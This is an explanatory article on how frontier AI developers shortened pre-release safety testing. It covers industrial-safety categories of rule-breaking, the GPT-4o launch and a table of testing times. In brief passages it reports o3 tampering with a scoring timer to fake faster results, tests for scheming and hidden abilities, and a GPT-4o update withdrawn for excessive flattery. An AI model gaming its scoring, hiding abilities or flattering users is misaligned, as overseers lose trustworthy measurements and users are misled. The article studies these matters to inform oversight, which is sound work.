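# Shortened safety testing of frontier AI models: violation, trade-off or error?

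## What are a situational violation and a pre-deployment safety test?

Developers run safety tests on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, before releasing it. In 2024 and 2025, insiders and outside testers reported that leading developers had cut the time for these tests to release models on a set date, and similar reports followed in 2026. These cases seem to fit what people who study industrial accidents call a situational violation, in which someone breaks a safety rule because the conditions of the job, such as too little time, make the rule hard to keep. Whether they do fit depends on exactly what the term covers and on who does what between a model's training and its launch.

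### Errors and violations

The vocabulary comes from railways, refineries and building sites. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (HSG48, 1999), a guide for managers from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides human failures into errors and violations. An error is an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and leads to a bad outcome. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure.

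Some errors are slips, in which someone carries out a correct plan incorrectly. A chemist working out quantities for a batch swapped two figures, so the reaction ran with only 70 per cent of the base it needed and exploded, destroying the plant. Other errors are lapses of memory, as when a tanker driver stopped to answer a telephone, then came back and drove away with the hose still attached.

Mistakes matter more for this subject, because in a mistake the person does what he meant to do, but it is the wrong thing. One operator knew that a tank took about half an hour to fill, so he ignored the high-level alarms when they went off early. Someone had fitted a wider pipe, so the tank filled faster than he expected and overflowed. HSE calls this a rule-based mistake because the operator applied a familiar rule to a case it no longer fitted. People can also make mistakes when no familiar rule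 exists and they have to reason from first principles. Before one tunnel collapse, the organisation had relied on a single expert's experience as its safeguard, although the expert had no reliable instruments for detecting that the tunnel was becoming unstable.

People who break rules at work mostly do it to get the job done in spite of the constraints on them, and very rarely out of malice. HSE distinguishes three kinds of violation:

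- A **routine** violation has become the normal way of working in a group. In a study of Dutch railways, 95 per cent of the workforce thought that they could not finish their work on time if they followed all the rules.
- A **situational** violation comes from the pressures of the job. Time pressure heads HSE's list of causes, followed by too few staff for the workload, missing equipment and extreme weather. The guide's example is a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had supplied harnesses, but the structure had nothing to fix them to.
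- An **exceptional** violation is rare and happens when something has already gone wrong. People facing a new problem break a rule in the false belief that the benefit outweighs the risk.

Safety bodies differ on how hard a rule must be to keep before breaking it counts as a situational violation. HSE writes that compliance "may be very difficult". The Energy Institute, a professional body, sets a stricter test in its briefing note *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), where following the rules strictly makes it impossible to get the job done. Ireland's regulator, the HSA, is looser. Its *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* gives the example of a worker who leaves off protective equipment because it is uncomfortable in the situation. Under the HSA's reading, almost any deadline would make breaking a testing rule situational, while under the Energy Institute's it matters a good deal whether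 anyone could have moved the deadline. The Energy Institute also has a separate type for rules that people break for the real or assumed benefit of their employer, and a rushed product launch could fit that type just as easily.

The categories are hard to separate in other ways too. The Dutch railway workers appear under routine violations, yet they gave time as their reason. HSE cautions on its website that a failure can be hard to place in a single category, and that mistakes by poorly trained people are often taken for violations. HSE's definition of an error also requires a bad result, whereas a violation can occur without one as long as there is a rule to break. Presumably, though, an overlooked hazard would count as an error even if nobody came to harm.

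### Rules that leave no way to do the job

The psychologist James Reason began studying violations after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008) explains how situational violations arise. When a technology is young, its procedures may simply tell people how to do the job and deal with foreseeable hazards. After each accident, the organisation amends the procedures, usually by forbidding an action that contributed to it. The range of permitted actions shrinks over time, but the range of actions people need to finish the work, within their operational or commercial limits, may not. Eventually the permitted actions no longer suffice, and workers must either break a rule or leave the job undone.

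His example is the coupling of railway wagons. A pilot engine pushes one set of wagons towards a stationary set, and a worker called a shunter has to join the two. British Rail prohibited shunters from staying between the wagons during this manoeuvre. They had to wait until the wagons had stopped before getting between them to make the coupling. Sometimes, however, the connecting shackle was too short to reach when the buffers, the sprung pads at the ends of the wagons, were fully extended. It reached only at the moment when the wagons first met and the buffers compressed, so the shunter had to be between the wagons already to couple them.

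Reason calls this the only immediate way to join such wagons. The word "immediate" matters because the railway could presumably have fitted longer shackles, but a shunter putting a train together could not. In the last years of British Rail, which ended in 1994, an unacceptable number of shunters died each year between the buffers.

According to Reason, they usually died because of an error they made while breaking the rule, in a place where errors can be fatal. People who first break a rule because they see no other way to do the job may then find that breaking it is also easier, and the situational violation becomes a habit. They believe that nothing bad will follow, and that belief can be mistaken, so one act can be both a violation and a mistake. Reason eventually sorted rule-related behaviour into twelve varieties, partly to account for such combinations.

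Chernobyl is a mixture too. The operators were helping to test a safety device, a generator meant to supply power for the two or three minutes between a power failure and the emergency diesels taking over. They should have abandoned the test when the reactor's power dropped to a dangerous level. Instead they carried on and shut down one safety system after another, hoping to finish while they still could. Both HSE and Reason use the case to illustrate exceptional violations. But Reason adds that the planners had written some of the violations into the test plan, including disconnecting the emergency cooling, and that the task made violations inevitable.

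The person who breaks a rule is often not the person who made it hard to keep. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, contrary to shipping regulations, and capsized. Reason points out that only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations, and that management had earlier refused to put warning lights on the bridge because of the expense. The crew's departure from the regulations was a violation. Refusing the lights was a bad decision about money and risk, but it need not have broken any rule. HSE uses the term "latent failures" for failures of this sort by managers, designers and others at a distance from the work. They stay hidden until some event exposes them, and HSE rates them at least as dangerous as the failures of people on the spot. Its list of organisational causes of accidents includes poor work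 planning that leads to high work pressure, and a launch date that leaves too little time for testing fits that description.

### From checkpoint to release

Developers differ in how they test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practices among its members in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, and OpenAI sets out its own process in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages. Staff can take some measurements on early checkpoints, but they may learn little from a standard set of test questions before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how the model responds. Much of the thorough testing therefore waits for a candidate close to the public version. That testing cannot fully begin until training is nearly over, so it has to fit into the time left before launch.

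Staff then test the candidate for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company was concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that signals a possible danger level. If more evidence seems necessary, the company can add "deep dives", such as consultations with experts or trials in a biology laboratory. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, which they call elicitation, and OpenAI treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what users may later get from it. OpenAI said it relied on automation because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to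 check them.

How long testing takes depends on the method. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a new model with older ones on mostly automated tests takes days. Another method checks whether the model can do something that attackers need and now lack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. For models near a danger level, this can take from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the candidate model, and longer if early findings need following up. The most realistic method simulates large parts of an attack, for instance by having novices work with and without the model and comparing their results. This takes so many resources that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. These are the industry's own figures for what its members do, and they don't establish how long an adequate test would need to be.

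Other people attack the safeguards, the measures that are supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. This is called red teaming, though developers sometimes use the term for tests of ability as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming from expert probing. In expert probing, specialists try their own scenarios on a model that answers any request, however harmful, and judge how much the model would help a novice.

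External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, may also get access before release. OpenAI reports giving them early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, a view of the model's written reasoning. The evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment that does not depend on their results. For one release of models that anyone could download and retrain, outsiders checked the company's methods instead of repeating its experiments, and that alone took several weeks. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI itself judges whether a release warrants independent testing, and promises it only "when available and feasible".

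The results of the automated tests go into a report for an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can find that the model has reached a danger level and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If safeguards are needed, the panel reviews a second report on whether they are good enough. It aims to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

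OpenAI has since changed parts of this. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for each area reported to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Some checks are also moving earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded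 assessments* that four outside organisations would work on assessments inside the company. Most of the disputed cases, though, date from when the main checks came shortly before release.

### Who tests and who sets the date

One group of people tests a model and another decides when to release it. At OpenAI, leadership decides, though the board committee can delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar division more generally. Most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision, so that the experts can judge safety without direct pressure from the project. The people who decide typically have the authority to stop a release, the standing to weigh safety against the organisation's other priorities, and formal responsibility for accepting any remaining risk.

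For the testers, the date is a condition of the job, much as the short shackle was for the shunter. They can work faster, leave things out or object, but they cannot give themselves more time. Leaders face pressure from competitors and investors, but they can change the date, and their role, as the Forum describes it, includes making trade-offs. The same shortened test may therefore need one description for the staff who carried it out and another for the executives who set the schedule.

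Shortening safety testing is a situational violation if a rule required the testing and people cut it short or skipped it because the launch date left them too little time. It is an open trade-off if those entitled to decide knowingly accepted more risk to launch earlier, and disclosed this to the people it affected. It is an error if they wrongly believed the shorter test was good enough.

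## How was GPT-4o tested before its May 2024 release?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024. The model accepted text, images or audio and could also reply in speech, although OpenAI held the voice feature back at first. This is the best-documented case of shortened testing because staff, company representatives and families who later sued OpenAI have all described how the company tested the model, though most of the insiders spoke anonymously.

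The fullest account is a *Washington Post* report from July 2024, which the *Sun Journal* reprinted. The reporters spoke to three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and to an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. Spokesperson Lindsey Held spoke on the record for the company.

### A fixed date and an unfinished model

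Outside red teamers began testing GPT-4o in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to OpenAI's published report on its tests, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In the first round, ten people sent one prompt at a time to checkpoints still in development. In the second, 30 people tried versions with early safeguards. In the third, 65 people tested later checkpoints and release candidates, and in the last, 65 people talked to final candidates through the iPhone app. In all, more than 100 people took part, and between them they spoke 45 languages.

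OpenAI gives only overall dates for this work, from early March to late June, so some of it happened after the launch. The last round probably took place after the launch, because it tested the voice mode. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that this feature was due in the autumn and that safety tests were still under way.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders had chosen a release date in May. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, attribute the choice largely to Google's developer conference on 14 May, where Google was due to present new AI features. Anonymous sources told them that OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI disputed this account and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

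The preparedness team realised that it would have little time with the finished model. Its representative told the *Post* that he had talked in April to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

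These preparations count in OpenAI's favour. Recruiting people and setting up equipment can take much of the time needed for a test with human participants, and the team could do both without the final model. With the fallback plan, leaders could also have responded to a bad result without either missing the date or releasing a dangerous model. But the plan could only help with problems found before 13 May, and rehearsal could not give testers more time to follow up a surprising result.

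OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing of the model had begun. One of the anonymous insiders complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The invitation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because under the fallback plan OpenAI would presumably have launched some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. It does suggest that nobody expected the launch date to move.

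### One week for the catastrophic-risk tests

Testers then fitted the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The preparedness representative confirmed that the tests took a week, so this claim doesn't come only from the company's critics.

Kahn and colleagues give a slightly different figure. One source told them teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the date. The two figures are close and may describe the same period, counted differently. According to this source, the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

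The *Wall Street Journal* published parts of this timeline first. Its report of 27 September 2024, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, included employees' complaints of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to a summary on Slashdot (2024). Kahn and colleagues write that several sources confirmed aspects of the timeline to them independently. But some sources may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so readers can't tell how many separate witnesses the reports rely on.

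Accounts differ on whether a week was enough. The preparedness representative said it was enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." Held denied that OpenAI had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing by the launch, and that the safety team had only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Both accounts could be true if staff had run all the tests but had not finished checking the results.

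Many of the employees who were unhappy with the process expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought. The company had announced the procedure only the previous year, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. Their complaint makes sense even if the model was harmless, because a company that gets used to rushing tests on a safe model may do the same with a dangerous one.

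The published results suggest that these employees were mostly right about the model. OpenAI tested it in four areas:

- In **cybersecurity**, testers gave it 172 hacking puzzles from competitions. With ten attempts at each, it solved 19 per cent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 per cent at professional level.
- In **autonomy**, they checked whether it could do things such as setting up another AI model on a remote server. It completed none of these tasks in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps.
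- For **biological threats**, they had experts and novices answer questions with the help of the internet, GPT-4o or a version specially trained not to refuse. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a low rating here, as it did for cybersecurity and autonomy.
- In **persuasion**, the model came out on the border between low and medium risk.

A few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed the ratings for hacking or autonomy, because the model was far from succeeding at either. Persuasion was closer to a boundary between ratings, and a dispute later broke out over it.

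### How the week fits with months of red teaming

The *Post*'s single week and the system card's months of outside testing refer to different work. The red teamers looked for a wide range of problems, such as sexual content, false information and imitation of people's voices. The preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks. OpenAI writes that it ran these tests too "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". The compressed week was presumably that final sweep. So OpenAI tested GPT-4o in various forms for months, but had about a week for the catastrophic-risk tests on the version it meant to release.

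How much this matters depends on how far the final version differed from the earlier ones. If they were nearly identical and the earlier results were well below any danger level, a short check of the final version might be enough. The system card's few comparisons between an early version and the released one show large changes. The early version refused 83 per cent of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have refused, and the released version refused 98 per cent. Accuracy on questions about a speaker's personal traits rose from 60 to 84 per cent. These improvements in safeguards don't show whether the model's dangerous abilities also changed.

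METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after the text version had launched. METR gave it 86 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and other fields, and found no significant increase over the earlier GPT-4 in the abilities it was tracking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model could scheme (game its overseers to achieve a goal) and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These findings support OpenAI's view that the release was safe, but they came too late to affect the decision.

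Andrew Strait, of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the *Post* that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully. The public learned from a newspaper, two months after GPT-4o's launch, that the tests had taken a week. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI rated each area of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under its policy, it would not release a model rated high until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

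To test how persuasive GPT-4o's text was, OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced with the model shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This was just enough for a medium rating under thresholds the company had set in advance.

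OpenAI also studied the voice version with more than 3,800 people. Audio clips from the model shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as clips of a human speaker, and conversations with it 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk low in both cases. When researchers surveyed participants again a week later, almost none of the effect remained. A study with a one-week follow-up could hardly fit into a single week of testing, but OpenAI had postponed the risky voice feature, which gave testers more time without delaying the main launch.

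According to the single source whom Kahn and colleagues cite for the nine days, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told others at the company that the model might present a high risk. If the finding was correct, OpenAI had released a model that it should have held back under its own policy.

OpenAI acknowledged that tests after the launch had produced higher ratings, but said these resulted from a flaw in the method and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It stood by the medium rating. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, which gave it confidence in its assessment.

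The first part of this reply is plausible. A year later, after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework, an AI safety researcher outside the company, also speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. He thought it reasonable to deal with the risk through the terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

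The appeal to safe use is less convincing, because people nudged by a chatbot towards a political opinion or a conspiracy theory might never notice, let alone report it. Kahn and colleagues give no scores from the later tests and no details of the flaw, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Either way, OpenAI was still getting conflicting results on its most borderline category after the model had reached the public, when it was too late for the fallback plan to be of use.

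### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. They claimed that Altman, the chief executive, had moved the launch forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning of Google's plans. It also alleges that the company then compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

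The family would have to prove these claims, which go further than the press reports. The complaint cites "reports" for the one-week figure, but neither the *Post* nor Kahn and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had planned months of evaluation and then abandoned it. Kahn and colleagues reported that Murati, not Altman, turned down the request for more time. Altman may have prompted her answer.

The Raines' lawyers also say the launch caused an exodus of safety researchers, starting with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the next day. But according to the *Post*, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, who described safety work as "rushed and not very solid." Saunders resigned in February 2024, so he could not have seen the May tests from the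 inside. But if his description is accurate, OpenAI was already rushing safety work before GPT-4o.

Other families have made the same allegation in a group of complaints from November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Two later complaints from Tech Justice Law Project, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also make it. Both quote the same anonymous employee from the *Post*'s report who complained about the party, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the evidence. The Florida Attorney General has also sued, alleging more broadly that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment.

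The testing that OpenAI compressed also did not cover the kind of harm that the Raines allege. The preparedness team spent its week testing for risks involving weapons, hacking, autonomy and political persuasion. A second or third week of the same tests would not have shown how the model responded to a suicidal teenager over thousands of messages.

The Raines' lawyers have a stronger argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. They infer from OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5, that the company originally tested GPT-4o's responses on self-harm with single prompts, and that the model scored 100 per cent. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

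OpenAI's testing of a later GPT-4o update had a similar omission. The company withdrew the update in April 2025, after four days, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no specific tests for this behaviour before the release.

The GPT-4o system card reports that during early testing in 2024, some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these instances appeared benign but that the longer-term effects needed further study.

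## How much testing time have later models had?

In July 2024, OpenAI said it had committed to allowing more time for safety tests than it had given GPT-4o. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. Goldbach reproduces the article, by Cristina Criddle, in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

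### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and some testers had less than a week to check it. One tester said, "I hope it is not a catastrophic mis-step, but it is reckless." The tester thought OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and was now hurrying because more people wanted it. Others attributed the rush to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

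They were comparing o3 with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 after six months of testing. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a one-week test would have missed them. A one-week test in 2025 might have missed less, because GPT-4's testers presumably had fewer ready-made tests and had to work out what to look for.

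The eight people also said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending too little on finding and reducing risks. For example, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. People familiar with such tests said they were expensive because the company has to hire outside experts, build special datasets and use its own engineers' time.

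OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, earlier versions of a model that it kept improving before launch. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

OpenAI did not dispute that testing now took less time. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

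The argument from automation is reasonable for some tests. Putting a fixed set of questions to a model doesn't take months, and the Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days. But automating one test doesn't speed up a trial with human participants or the investigation of a strange result. It also doesn't help outside groups, which use their own tests and were among those short of time. Nor does it answer the complaint that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI could address that complaint by running its old and new procedures on the same model and publishing the problems found with each.

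### METR's three weeks with o3

The original article said that "some testers" had less than a week with o3. Other outlets simplified this. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that the company used to allow months and "now gives just days." The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compared GPT-4's six months with "just days" for o3.

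At least one tester, METR, had longer with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR said it lasted "only three weeks". Fifteen working days make three weeks, so both figures probably refer to the same period.

The figures are compatible with the newspaper's. METR tested earlier checkpoints, while OpenAI says its outside assessors as a group received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. An assessor who received only a final candidate could easily have had less than a week with it. The American and British government institutes, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs also tested the models, and some of them may be the testers who complained.

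In its three weeks of testing, METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, longer than METR had projected from earlier models. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. In one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that its program seemed to take almost no time.

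METR still thought its testing had been too quick to show the most that o3 could do. It wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test...* quotes METR as expecting higher scores from more elicitation, so METR's estimate of an hour and a half is best read as a minimum.

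METR didn't conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, and it thought that more than a lack of time had limited its testing. It wrote that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk. It had seen no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but this might not have been visible in the model's answers. Detecting it would probably require looking at the model's internal reasoning, so another month with the same access might not have settled the question.

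### Times disclosed since 2023

Developers and evaluators have published testing times for only some models. Michael Chen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did most of the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. He quotes his sources, but asks readers who need verified information to check the originals. His entry for o3 matches OpenAI's system card. Most other entries in the table below come only from his list, so they are less certain.

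The latest figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. One more comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays another *Financial Times* report. In the table, UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

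| Release | Model | Tester | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Unnamed testers | Six months | Goldbach |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Chen |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 12 days | Chen |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | Chen |
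| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3 | Some testers | Less than a week | Goldbach |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | Chen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week each | Chen |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | Chen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | Chen |
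| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | Chen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Chen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Chen |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 working days | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | Ticong |
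| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

GPT-4 had much more testing time than any later model. Chen's list supports the newspaper's figure of six months, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. Testing time had already fallen sharply well before o3. GPT-4o's final tests for catastrophic risk took about a week in May 2024, and METR had six days with o1-preview that September.

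But GPT-4's six months and METR's six days were for different kinds of work. OpenAI had asked GPT-4's experts to probe the model however they liked and give general feedback, whereas METR ran a set of tasks to measure particular abilities. It is fairer to compare GPT-4's six months with the roughly ten weeks that red teamers had with GPT-4o before its launch, or with the several weeks that Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent on GPT-5. (Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was hardly independent.) On this comparison, OpenAI cut the time a great deal, but from months to weeks rather than days.

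No overall trend in testing time is visible after 2024. The clearest comparison is between models from the same developer tested by the same organization. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. So METR was getting more time at about the time the *Financial Times* ran its story.

By contrast, the British institute's testing time with Anthropic's models mostly fell. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Four models are too few to establish a decline, especially as the institute also tested Mythos 5, which came between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1.

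Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, and Chen warns that his list may not represent the industry. The testing times he lists could be shorter or longer than is typical. Evaluators have most reason to mention their time when it was short, because it explains the limits of their results, but a developer can leave out an embarrassingly short window. Chen lists one model from Google DeepMind and none from xAI or Meta, though those companies may have published figures that he doesn't include.

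Testing times are shorter partly because developers now release models so often. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026. If each model had needed six months of testing, Opus 4.6 would have been out of date before it reached the public. A smaller step from the previous model probably does often call for a shorter test, but developers can't be sure how big the step is until they have tested the new model.

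### Days on the calendar and days of work

Testers often work for only part of a testing window. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. One could count this as four weeks of access or three weeks of evaluation. CAISI had one week to test Opus 4.5, and Chen's source mentions at least two or three days of red teaming in that time.

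Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second one ten days before. Apollo indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

Testers can also do more with a given number of days if the developer tells them more. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It used its ten working days of access to add three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models at training a small language model as fast as possible, but fell short of experts in the other two tests, which needed more judgement. METR called the assessment preliminary and thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

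This was a sensible way to use two weeks, because METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in that time and did not need to. But it means METR's conclusions depend partly on the company whose model it was judging. METR also said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its policies.

These figures leave out the developers' own testing, which is most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip. That would take a single chip almost 23 years, but a company with thousands of them can finish it in days. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's claim that a shorter test can still be thorough.

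Some evidence takes time to gather, no matter how much computing power a company has. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about how well Mythos 5.1 behaves is somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less. Individual tests are also getting longer, now that models can work on their own for days. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a web browser without human help. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. A team with three days could run many such trials at once, but it would have little time to correct a mistake in the set-up and start again.

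### The complaints of 2026

The complaints returned on 24 July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time before a release, "in some cases just days instead of weeks." The testers and models are unnamed, so nobody can match the claim to the figures in the table. It is believable, since SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 that spring. But other testers had been getting only days since 2024, so the report does not show that conditions had worsened for everyone.

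Testers given a week of access could get much less than a week of testing done, because their access was also restricted. According to Axios, researchers often shared one connection to a model with other testing groups, and the developer limited how many requests they could send. They soon reached the limit and could not run large evaluations in the time they had.

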